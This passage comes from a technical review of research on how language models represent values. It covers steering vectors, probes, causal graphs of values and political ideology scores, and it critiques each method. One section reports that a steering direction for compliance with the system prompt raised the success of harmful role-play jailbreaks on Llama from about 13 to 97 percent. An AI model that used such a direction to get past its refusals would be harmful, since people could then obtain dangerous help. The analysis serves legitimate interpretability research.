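On Qwen, the directly optimised vectors steer about as well as most of the compared ones, though their circle score is 0.11, against 0.51 for the sparse-autoencoder vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues call the steering performance "comparable", which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, where three of the four compared methods steered more than twice as far as any optimised one. Even on Llama, vectors with no trace of the circle still raised accuracy by 6 to 7.5 points.

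The centring step may be part of the explanation. The circle score uses the 20 vectors after subtracting their average, while steering uses the full vectors. That average is roughly a push towards a person's supporting argument and away from a machine's objection, and every test question offers that choice. It could therefore raise accuracy on any of the values without representing them. Steering with the average alone would show how much of the gain comes from it.

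A more general explanation is that very different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, work this out for small steering strengths. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to an activation changes the model's logits by approximately $\alpha J\mathbf{v}$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If the later layers ignore some direction $\mathbf{v}_0$, then $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, and

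$$J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v} + J\mathbf{v}_0 = J\mathbf{v}$$

So $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0$ steer equally well. In a toy model whose answer depends only on the first of two numbers, adding the vector (1, 5) has the same effect as adding (1, −5), even though their cosine similarity is −0.92.

If the answer to each question depends only on the gap between two logits, then each question constrains a vector along only one direction, at least for small pushes. The 180 training questions for a value therefore constrain at most 180 directions, while Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096. One could scramble the circle by adding to each of 20 vectors a different direction that the questions don't constrain, without changing any of the answers.

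Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried this on two models with five traits, such as formality and politeness. They compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along which activations varied most. Cosines between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation in how strongly they showed the trait. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because the texts would also score alike if neither vector had much effect, which is a natural suspicion when two vectors point in partly opposite directions. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* similarly reports that putting personality vectors at right angles to each other barely changed how the models behaved.

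The same reasoning applies to the vectors that do form a circle. A mean-difference vector includes every difference between the activations for two sets of answers, even differences that later layers don't use. The circular arrangement could therefore come partly from information about the arguments that doesn't affect the model's answers. The transfer results are the best evidence that at least some of the arrangement does affect the answers, provided those results hold up when no argument is used for two values. A sharper test would recompute the circle score using only the part of each vector that changes the logits.

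## Values a model shows by default and values it plays on request

Suppose someone asks a model whether to miss a religious festival for a work trip, and the model recommends going to the festival. If it gives that advice to anyone who asks, the advice reflects a default value. If a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) told it to answer as a devout person, the value belongs to the role. A model can also accurately represent a value that a text merely describes, such as the devotion of a woman in a story who turns down the trip, without advising anyone.

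A direction could come from any of these. Dang et al. and Abootorabi et al. computed their vectors from texts that people or other models had written, so their vectors start out as directions for described values.

### Separating a value from its usual topics

The unmatched texts that Jin and colleagues collected mixed security with digital and financial matters, which can carry over into a vector computed from them. In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, the first for how far a text favours security and the second for how much it concerns computers. If texts in favour of security average (1, 0.9) and texts against it average (−1, 0.1), the vector is the difference, (2, 0.8). Adding it to the activation for a question about retirement savings would push the answer towards security, but also towards computers. If both sets of texts averaged 0.5 on computers, the vector would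 be (2, 0).

Jin and colleagues' method, ConVA, aims for this second case. GPT-4o writes 100 texts in favour of each value, in the first and third person and as both statements and questions. It then writes an opposite for each text, keeping the scenario, grammar and sentence structure as similar as possible. In one pair, a school principal either introduces an anti-bullying programme to keep students safe or decides against it because students should learn to handle conflicts themselves. The opposite text has to justify the character's choice so that the two sets don't also differ in whether they disapprove of the character. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged between 95 and 99 percent of them suitable.

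A probe then learns to tell the two sets apart at each layer, and its weights, scaled to length one, become the value vector. Jin and colleagues add just enough of the vector for the probe to reach a chosen level of confidence $P_0$:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

If the probe's score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ is −1, its weight vector has length 2 and $P_0$ is 0.9, the strength $\epsilon$ is (2.2 + 1) / 2, or 1.6. If the probe's probability is already at least $P_0$, $\epsilon$ is 0.

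On Llama-2-7b-chat, three human raters judged that 79 to 87 percent of the answers steered with ConVA favoured the intended value. The figures were 47 to 52 percent for ordinary mean-difference steering and 30 to 43 percent for a prompt telling the model that it held the value. The comparison with mean-difference steering doesn't isolate the effect of matching the texts, because the two methods also use different layers and steering strengths. Comparing ConVA with a version that uses unmatched texts does isolate that effect, and Jin and colleagues report that this version performed worse across the ten values.

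Matching removes differences in topic, but it can't distinguish holding a value from using its vocabulary. Jin and colleagues also identified the tokens that each vector makes more likely in the late layers of Llama-3-8B. For universalism, these include "kindness" and "compassion" but also "universal" and "UNIVERS", so the vector seems to represent the value's name as well as its meaning.

ConVA also worked about as well when a prompt told the model to play someone who violates the target value, so the steering was strong enough to override a role. But on four subjects from a general knowledge test, steering lowered accuracy from 47.6 to 27.2 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding a classifier that switches steering off for questions unrelated to the value. Steering this strong provides little evidence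 about which values the model would have expressed on its own.

### Answers with and without a role

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* starts from models' own answers to 26,334 opening questions, which the researchers collected from real conversations with chatbots. The models answered under two conditions. In one, the system prompt was empty, and in the other, it defined one of Schwartz's ten values and instructed the model to prioritise it. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers took the mean difference in activation, over all tokens, between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't.

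This gives an unprompted and a prompted vector for each value at each layer. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, all instruction-tuned.

The unprompted vectors, which the paper calls "intrinsic", don't show that a model favours a value. The method produces a vector for power as well as for benevolence, even if the model rarely recommends pursuing power. The answers that express a value also respond to different questions from the answers that don't. In the paper's example for achievement, the first kind of answer is about getting a higher salary, and the second is about no longer measuring one's worth by productivity. The model may just be helping each person with what they asked for. The vector would then mix the model's tendencies with its users' topics and aims, which is the problem that Jin and colleagues tried to remove.

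The unprompted and prompted vectors for a value overlap at every layer. The paper reports that removing the overlap takes away 32 to 73 percent of the prompted vectors' length. If this means that the vectors become that much shorter, the original cosines were between 0.73 and 0.96. If it means that the removed part is 32 to 73 percent as long as the original vector, they were between 0.32 and 0.73. By comparison, two unrelated directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of Qwen2.5-7B's activations would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

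To see what each part does, the researchers steered the models with the full vectors and with each vector minus its overlap with the other. They added the vectors mostly at layers 12 to 15 of Qwen2.5-7B and 11 to 14 of Llama. The table shows the change, averaged over the ten values, on Schwartz's questionnaire (a six-point scale) and in free-form answers (scored from 0 to 10 by GPT-4o).

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B, questionnaire | Qwen2.5-7B, free-form | Llama-3.1-8B, questionnaire | Llama-3.1-8B, free-form |
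|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 | +1.22 | +0.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 | +1.73 | +0.45 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 | +0.26 | −0.06 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 | +1.10 | +0.22 |

Subtracting the overlap between the two vectors removes most of the unprompted vector's effect on questionnaire scores, while the prompted vector keeps more than half of its effect. At any given layer, the subtraction shortens both vectors by the same proportion, because the proportion depends only on the angle between them. The prompted vector must therefore contain something besides the overlap that raises questionnaire scores.

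Part of this may be a tendency to choose the top of a scale. One of the five prompt templates gives the model a score of 6 out of 6 for the value, and another shows it answering "Strongly agree" to a question about the value. In Qwen's free-form answers, which involve no scale, the two remainders work about equally well. In Llama's, the prompted remainder still works better, but the effects are small.

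Subtracting the overlap changes the steering vector but removes nothing from the model's own activations, so it isn't an ablation. It can show which part of the vector changes the model's answers when steering, but not whether unsteered answers depend on either part.

### Neurons behind the vectors

The same study looked for the parts of the model that produce these directions. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the activation:

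$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how active neuron $i$ is for the current text, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector it adds. A neuron can move the activation along a value vector only if its $\mathbf{w}_i$ points partly in that direction.

For each value, the unprompted and prompted vectors define a plane. The researchers kept the neurons whose vectors have the largest components in that plane, for instance the top 15 percent, and grouped them by angle. Suppose the unprompted vector is (4, 3) and the prompted one is (4, −3). Their shared direction is (1, 0). They differ in the second number, so the direction specific to the unprompted vector is (0, 1) and the one specific to the prompted vector is (0, −1). A neuron that adds (2, 0.5) is within 30 degrees of the shared direction, so it counts as shared. A neuron that adds (1, −3) is within 30 degrees of (0, −1),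 so it counts as specific to prompting. One that adds (1, 1) is more than 30 degrees from all three directions, so it belongs to no group.

Because the prompted side is defined as the opposite of the unprompted side, a neuron "specific to prompting" might only counteract unprompted expression, so it helps to test what the neurons do by amplifying them. When the researchers multiplied the activity of the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B by seven, English questionnaire scores rose by 1.28 points, compared with 0.66 for neurons specific to prompting and 0.03 for those specific to unprompted answers. Doubling the activity in Llama ranked the groups in the same order, with rises of 1.07, 0.59 and 0.43. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, all three groups had about the same effect.

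Only the directions that the vectors share resemble Schwartz's circle, so most of what is specific to a value seems to lie in what role-played and unprompted answers have in common.

### A direction for following instructions

For each of the ten values, we can subtract the unprompted vector from the prompted one. The ten resulting differences resemble one another, with an average cosine of 0.476, so role-played expression differs from unprompted expression in a similar way across values as distinct as power and benevolence.

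The researchers suspected that the average difference vector represented compliance with the system prompt. They tested this with harmful requests and system prompts that told the model to play, for example, a notorious explosives expert. Adding the vector raised the success rate of these attacks on Llama from 13.3 to 97.2 percent on one set of requests and from 23.8 to 90.4 percent on another. The vector also made models better at following instructions about gender in translation, where there is nothing to refuse, so its effect does not seem to come only from weakening refusals.

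The vectors probably contain such a component because of how they are built. When a prompt asks for a value and the answer lacks it, the model has often failed to follow the prompt. Subtracting these answers from the ones that show the value therefore captures instruction-following along with the value. Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors may contain something similar, since a vector built from other countries still made the model answer more like a local.

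Prompted vectors also favour words associated with the value more strongly. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards achievement with the prompted vector, the model's most frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals". With the unprompted vector, they included "work", "project" and "high". Some of this difference came from the prompts, which name the value. When the researchers described the behaviour without naming the value, the share of distinct word pairs in the answers rose from 0.280 to 0.348, about the same as the 0.346 for unprompted vectors. But the prompted vectors still favoured a narrow set of words. Their score for how evenly they spread probability over the vocabulary rose only from 0.141 to 0.159, compared with 0.313 for unprompted vectors.

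### Random vectors and real people's priorities

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether value vectors act as intended. It built vectors for 31 values from matched pairs like those in ConVA. A model steered with these vectors writes a comment from the standpoint of each relevant value, and a second model combines the comments into one answer. For each scenario, the score is the share of the values at stake that the answer covers.

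Zheng and colleagues also steered with random vectors, the control missing from Dang and colleagues' experiment. When Llama-2-7B combined the comments, coverage was 35.9 percent with value vectors, 22.3 percent with random vectors and 20.8 percent without any comments. When Qwen2.5-7B combined them, the figures were 36.5, 25.8 and 32.4 percent. Most of the gap between value and random vectors for Qwen arose because random steering lowered coverage, so a comparison with random vectors can exaggerate how much a value vector adds.

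Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether steering could make Llama-3.1-8B's advice match real people's priorities. They used 152 profiles from an American survey and steered towards the two values most relevant to each person and question. GPT-4o-mini then rated which values the advice expressed. The rank correlation between these ratings and the person's priorities was 0.13 without steering, 0.34 with steering vectors alone and 0.37 with a prompt about the relevant values. Combining the vectors with the prompt raised it to 0.48. This may be because prompts and vectors affect the model in partly different ways, or just because using both steers it more strongly.

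Advice matched worst for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that these values run against the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. Their breakdown by people's top value supports this, but it also suggests that the vectors moved the advice about as far for these people as for everyone else, though from a worse starting point. In the two groups with the worst match, the correlation was −0.04 without steering, and vectors alone raised it by 0.19 and 0.26, compared with about 0.2 on average. A vector can therefore steer quite effectively towards power in a model that seldom favours it by default.

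### When the role changes the reading

A model's position along a value direction during ordinary use can show its default values only if the direction keeps its meaning from one conversation to the next. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this meaning may change.

They trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. Because they recorded activations while the model was reading "Yes" or "No", they could score both answers to every question $q$. They then added up the differences:

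$$M = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a_q^{+}) - \phi(q, a_q^{-})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_q^{+}$ the correct answer and $a_q^{-}$ the incorrect one. A question adds 5 if its correct answer scores 3 and its incorrect answer scores −2, and subtracts 5 if those scores are reversed.

In the simplest test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, $M$ turned negative, and a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, so the probes might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true or ethical.

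Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factual probe with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers to general science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung with each change of speaker. Science fiction stories changed them much less, even one about a language model gaining consciousness. The readings thus seem to depend more on the role a model is playing than on what it has just read.

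The effect of steering also reversed after the chakra conversation, though not after the one about consciousness. A direction that normally made the model answer "yes" more often made it do so less often. This direction was taken from the token before the answer and was not the one the factual probe used, so the test doesn't show what the probe's direction does.

These experiments didn't test the cultural map or Schwartz's values, and the evidence on ethics comes only from opposite day. But a probe for secular values could fail in the same way. If it were trained on conversations in which the model plays no role and usually gives secular answers, it might learn to detect whichever answer fits the conversation. It would then label a devout character's prayers as secular. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so results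 from the small models that Dang and colleagues steered may not reliably indicate how stable such directions are in larger models.

### From roles to defaults

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to play many devout and many secular people, and finds a direction in the model's activations that separates their answers. The model evidently represents the difference between these roles, and steering along the direction may change its answers. Since the model is following a prompt in both groups, any component that represents obedience to the prompt should mostly cancel out of the direction.

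The direction between the devout and secular characters still doesn't show how the model behaves without a role. For example, if the first number in an activation stood for secularity and the second for playing a role, the devout characters might average (−4, 6), the secular ones (4, 6), and the model without a role (1, 0). The default would look slightly secular along that direction. But its second number is 6 lower than that of either group, and at that distance the first number may no longer affect answers in the same way. A model can even portray the values named in a role inaccurately. GPT-4o's default answers were closer to Finnish opinion than its answers when playing a Finn.

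A researcher could find a direction for default values by asking the same question many times without assigning a role, then comparing the answers that favour the festival with those that favour the work trip. This would keep the topic constant, as ConVA does, while using the model's own answers. If the model recommends the festival every time, the researcher has no contrasting answers to compare, but has learned the model's default on that question without examining its activations.

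## Which values move together when a model's features are changed

If a model's values were organised like a person's, pushing it towards tradition should also make it more conformist and less interested in novelty. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, measured these side effects in two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. They concluded that the models' value structure differs significantly from the human one, despite training meant to align the models with human values. They found some structure, at least in Llama, but their experiment is a poor test of whether it resembles the structure of human values.

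### From answers to a graph

The questions come from ValueBench, a benchmark built from psychological questionnaires. Kang and colleagues kept the 17 values with more than 20 questions each. These include achievement, empathy, resilience, uncertainty avoidance and social cynicism, as well as "anxiety disorder", which few people would call a value.

A typical question is whether one should always be nice to others. The model writes a short thought and then answers yes or no. An answer in favour of the value counts as 1, an answer against it as −1, and an unsure answer as 0. A value's score is the average over its questions, and the 17 scores make up a profile.

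To get many different profiles from each model, Kang and colleagues varied both the prompt and the model's activations. They gave the model either no role or one of 100 roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. Every prompt included the instruction to answer "according to your values". To change the activations, they picked the 25 sparse autoencoder features that stood out most on the words "your values" and multiplied one feature at a time by 100 on those words. Combining 101 prompts with 25 features gave 2,525 profiles per model.

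The Peter-Clark algorithm turns the profiles into a graph of which values depend directly on which. It starts with a line between every pair of values and removes the lines that the data don't require. Suppose that resilience correlates at 0.6 with positive coping, coping at 0.5 with achievement, and resilience at 0.3 with achievement. The algorithm checks whether resilience and achievement are still related among profiles with the same coping score, using a partial correlation:

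$$\frac{0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.5^2)}} = 0$$

Resilience and achievement aren't correlated once coping is held fixed, so the method removes the line between them and leaves a chain with coping in the middle. The arrows in this chain could run from resilience through coping to achievement, from achievement through coping to resilience, or outwards from coping to both, because all three arrangements produce the same correlations.

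Some patterns do determine which way the arrows point. If resilience and achievement were uncorrelated overall, but each still correlated with coping as before, their partial correlation with coping held fixed would be −0.43. This happens when both values influence coping, because a profile with low resilience must then have high achievement to reach the same coping score. The algorithm would therefore point both arrows at coping.

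In its standard form, the method assumes that nothing outside the graph influences two values at once, but here the roles and the boosted features can. If playing a priest makes a model both more religious and more sociable, the graph may contain an arrow between those values even though neither affects the other. The threshold for keeping a line is also low, because with 2,525 profiles a correlation of about 0.04 is statistically significant at the 0.05 level used. It is safer to read the arrows as showing which values tend to change together than as showing causes.

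### How well the graph predicts side effects

Kang and colleagues tested the graphs on 25 new roles and on questions they had held back. Whenever steering changed one value's score, they checked the other 16. According to the graph, values that can be reached from the steered value by following arrows should also change, and the rest should not. They ran the same test on a reference graph that GPT-4o wrote from Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often the scores changed, in percent.

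| Model and steering method | Model's own graph: should change | Model's own graph: should stay | GPT-4o's graph: should change | GPT-4o's graph: should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, roles | 69 | 56 | 51 | 60 |
| Gemma-2B, features | 57 | 51 | 43 | 53 |
| Llama3-8B, roles | 57 | 47 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama3-8B, features | 74 | 46 | 49 | 55 |

When features were steered in Gemma, the values that the model's own graph marks as affected changed 57 percent of the time, and those it marks as unaffected changed 51 percent of the time. Using the graph therefore improves a guess about any one value by only 6 percentage points, although its 57 percent is well above the 43 percent it is compared with. The Llama result is much stronger, with a gap of 28 points.

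GPT-4o's graph did worse than chance. In all four rows, the values it marks as affected changed less often than the others, while randomly placed arrows would produce no gap on average. Part of the lead over this reference graph therefore comes from how unusually bad it is.

A graph could also predict well just because it reflects which values change easily. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected, not on the one they had steered. If uncertainty avoidance changes under almost any steering, a graph with many arrows leading to it will predict well whichever value is steered. Kang and colleagues could check this by comparing their graphs with a rule that ignores which value was steered. They could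 also test new features, since they appear to have used the same 25 to build and test the graphs.

The scoring makes changes easy to find because it counts any difference in a value's score, however small. A value with just over 20 questions has only about six in the test, and if each answer had an 11 percent chance of flipping, at least one of the six would flip about half the time. That is close to the rates for values that should have stayed the same. But yes-or-no answers can also hide large changes. If a model gives its more probable answer, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 51 to 49 percent changes the score, but a fall from 95 to 55 percent doesn't.

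Kang and colleagues also argue that features are more precise than roles. Roles moved an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while features moved 4.3 and 4.2. It is unclear how they counted these, because if roles moved 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values, about 85 percent of the other values should have changed each time, but the table has 69 and 56 percent. Features may have moved fewer values because their overall effect was weaker, since a role changes what the model is told about itself and a feature changes the activations on two words.

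### Strong pushes

Multiplying a feature by 100 can take an activation far outside its normal range. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) shows the risk of steering too strongly, since value scores fell sharply at strengths above 1. The study then used 1 as its standard strength. Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths at which each model still wrote coherent text, and stayed within it. Kang and colleagues don't describe a similar calibration.

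Two findings make it unlikely that the steered models were answering at random. With steering, the share of responses in which the written thought and the final answer disagreed went from 18 to 20 percent in Gemma and stayed at 15 percent in Llama. When steering changed several answers about one value, roughly four in five changed in the same direction.

Their evidence that the effects carry over to new roles is weaker. For each feature and value, they recorded the shares of roles in which the score rose, fell or stayed the same, then computed the cosine between the training and test shares. Most of the cosines are high, but a cosine can be high even when the effect reverses. If a feature raised a value in 10 percent of the training roles, lowered it in 10 percent of the test roles, and left it unchanged in the rest, the cosine would still be 0.99.

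Boosting randomly chosen features by the same factor would show how much of the movement is specific to these 25 features. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. This suggests that the side effects of moderate steering depend on the direction chosen, but that may not hold for a hundredfold increase.

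### GPT-4o's idea of human values

To show that the models differ from people, Kang and colleagues would need to know how the 17 values are related in people. For this they relied on GPT-4o instead of human data. They prompted it to draw as many relevant causal links as possible from "theoretical principles like Schwartz's Theory" and common sense, and gave examples such as greater understanding leading to empathy.

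Schwartz's theory is a poor basis for such a graph. Only achievement appears by name both in his list of ten values and among the 17, and the theory is little help in relating resilience to an interest in aesthetics. It also isn't a theory of causes. It does predict that opposing values will move in opposite directions, but Kang and colleagues recorded only whether a score changed, so their test couldn't detect this.

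Gemma and Llama each wrote a reference graph too, and these predicted side effects about as poorly as GPT-4o's. A graph based on ValueBench's own grouping of the values had too few links to give reliable results. So the models seem unable to describe how their own answers vary, but this isn't evidence about people.

Answers from many people to the same questions would be a better reference. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues had people and models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, so their priorities can be compared directly. One could run the Peter-Clark algorithm on people's answers, though these would differ because of their life experiences rather than because someone had boosted a feature.

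Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, came closer to using human data. They trained three models towards 24 traits, such as narcissism and cooperation, one at a time, and measured how each of the other traits changed. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted these changes from a list of correlations in published research on human personality. When the models were trained on example answers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the observed changes. The correlation was higher, at 0.58, for predictions that simply used each trait's average change across all the other training runs.

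This suggests that models share some of the human pattern, but that much of what changes when we train a model has little to do with the trait we targeted. Some changes were even the opposite of the human pattern. For instance, training on cooperation made the models less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests. These results are only loosely comparable to those of Kang and colleagues, because traits aren't quite values and training changes a model more permanently than steering does.

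Their two models may also be unrepresentative. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) used prompts to shift the values of eight models and found that the correlations between values were more alike among large models from different families than among small models from the same family. Graphs from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters may therefore mostly reflect the quirks of small models.

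### Features for individualism and collectivism

Kang and colleagues chose features for their link to the words "your values" and then looked at what those features did. In a January pilot, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*) instead started from the contrast between individualism and collectivism and searched for features that control it.

The researchers took 16 claims from a psychological scale and had a Qwen model write 20 situations for each claim. Each situation came with an individualist and a collectivist reaction, which made 320 contrastive pairs. They ran the pairs through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model tested throughout their study, and kept features that were active in at least 64 more individualist texts than collectivist ones, or the reverse. They then steered the model with these features and checked the effect on a single question.

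Zhang and colleagues report "numerous" working features and show excerpts for two. Without steering, the model said that independence and interdependence both matter but interdependence matters more. With either feature at a strength of +20, it favoured independence and self-reliance. At −20, it still favoured interdependence, and with one of the features its answer was nearly the same as without steering.

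The excerpts show that changing a single feature can reverse the model's stated preference, at least on this question. They can't show how reliable the effect is, or whether the features also affect advice about family or work. They also don't establish that the model has a single dimension running from collectivism to individualism, because almost all the visible change is in one direction. One steered answer praises self-reliance as the basis of self-determination for individuals and nations. A feature for independence in general, including political independence, could produce that answer without representing the loose social ties that Hofstede meant by individualism.

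Another concern is that the pilot changed features at a strength of 20. Zhang and colleagues, who measure strength in multiples of a feature's highest recorded activation, used 5 in their main experiments on personality because it changed the answers with little damage to the model.

The main experiments also show why the steering test was necessary. One feature was active in 88 percent of texts about conscientious reactions and 10 percent of texts about the opposite, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. Arif and colleagues studied whether models resist false statements about local customs, and similarly found that individual features predicted the response far better than they controlled it. A quick check by a language model may also accept too many features. Of 723 candidate features for personality, a Qwen model accepted 286, while a panel of three psychologists accepted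 138, including 103 that Qwen had also accepted.

### Similar angles, different side effects

Kang and colleagues' conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that some steering vectors form a rough version of Schwartz's circle. They never computed a vector for any of their 17 values, so their experiment has no angles to compare with the circle. Even if it did, similar angles wouldn't guarantee similar side effects.

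The reason is that a side effect depends on the later layers as well as on the vector. The approximation that Venkatesh and Kurapath used for logits applies to value scores too. If $\mathbf{g}_j$ records how strongly the score on value $j$ responds to each number in the activation, steering with value $i$'s vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ changes that score by about

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$$

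*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the same approximation for the effect of one feature on another. The angle between two steering vectors depends on $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ but not on $\mathbf{g}_j$.

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose the vector for tradition is (1, 0) and the vector for conformity is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, so they are neighbours, as Schwartz would expect. Suppose also that adding 1 to the first number raises both conformity and tradition by 1, while adding 1 to the second raises conformity by 0.5 and lowers tradition by 2. With $\alpha = 1$, steering towards tradition then raises both values by 1, but steering towards conformity raises conformity by 1.1 and lowers tradition by 0.4.

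Ong and colleagues found that among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't correctly predict the sign of both effects. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Most of the behaviours they tested concern how an assistant writes, so the figure might be different for values.

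Geometry does help predict side effects, however. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, as the overlap between the two trait vectors would suggest, but the increase in carelessness was only 18 percent as large as the increase in nervousness. Using geometry alone, Duan could partly predict how widely a feature's side effects would spread. The rank correlation was 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.09 in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

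Traits can also act as opposites in a model's behaviour without having opposite directions in its activations. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues compared the directions in which training had moved the activations of Qwen3-8B. Traits that behaved as opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, did not have opposite directions. After the researchers removed the part common to all the directions, these pairs were no more opposed than random pairs.

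Studies that record whether a value rises or falls find patterns more like those in people than Kang and colleagues do. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered models with vectors from contrastive pairs, neighbouring values tended to gain more than distant ones. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steering along an axis from care to authority moved Schwartz values such as benevolence and tradition in the expected direction in 76 percent of 84 cases (six outcomes in each of 14 models), compared with 50 percent by chance. These cases provide less evidence than 84 independent results would, because two of the six outcomes are broad categories that contain the other four.

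When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two conflicting values at once, one often dominated the other. For instance, conformity tended to dominate hedonism. Schwartz's circle places these two values in conflict, but it doesn't predict which one will dominate in a model.

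## The liberal-conservative axis of American politics

Researchers have trained probes to predict legislators' positions on the liberal-conservative axis from a model's activations, and tested them on legislators left out of the training. Political scientists calculate these positions from recorded votes. Nobody appears to have run the same test for the cultural map, and the political data suit it better. Each score describes one person rather than a whole country and comes from votes rather than survey answers, and a single Congress supplies more than 500 scores.

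### From votes to a score

The liberal-conservative dimension comes from DW-NOMINATE, a method that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed to place members of Congress by how they vote. Poole explains the idea in *Spatial Models of Parliamentary Voting* (2005). Each legislator is represented by one point, and each vote by two, one for the result if the proposal passes and one for the result if it fails. Legislators usually vote for the result closer to their own point.

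In *NOMINATE and American Political History*, Everson, Valelly and Wiseman describe a hypothetical moderate hawk who wants to spend $300 billion on defence. This legislator would be unhappy with $250 billion and unhappier with $200 billion, but could go either way between $299 billion and $301 billion. Legislators also sometimes vote for the result further from what they want, for reasons that the model leaves out; in their example, a niece promises dinner and the opera in return for a vote.

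In a simplified version with one dimension, the probability of a yes vote is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\beta\left[e^{-d_y^2/2} - e^{-d_n^2/2}\right]\right)$$

Here $d_y$ is the legislator's distance from the result of passing the proposal, $d_n$ is the distance from the result of rejecting it, and $\beta$ sets how closely votes follow positions. The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. Suppose the result of passing a bill is at −0.3, the result of rejecting it is at 0.5, and $\beta$ is 5. A legislator at −0.5 votes yes with probability 0.97, one at 0 with probability 0.64, and one at 0.6 with probability 0.05.

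We know how members voted but not their positions. The method searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It ignores votes where the losing side had less than 2.5 percent. The scores run from −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative.

As with the cultural map, people named the dimension after calculating it, and the calculation uses only information about who voted with whom. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to the scores, notes that when the parties disagree about several things at once, the main dimension combines them all. One dimension hasn't always been enough. Everson and colleagues describe Southern Democrats of the New Deal era who voted for liberal economic policies and against anti-lynching laws, so they were liberal on one dimension and conservative on another. In recent Congresses, one dimension accounts for nearly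 all of the voting. A probe trained on recent scores therefore learns whatever mixture of taxes, guns, abortion and religion currently divides Democrats from Republicans.

### A probe on every attention head

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for this dimension in three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They used the scores of the president and everyone who served in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, 552 politicians in total. They asked each model for a statement by each politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written anything.

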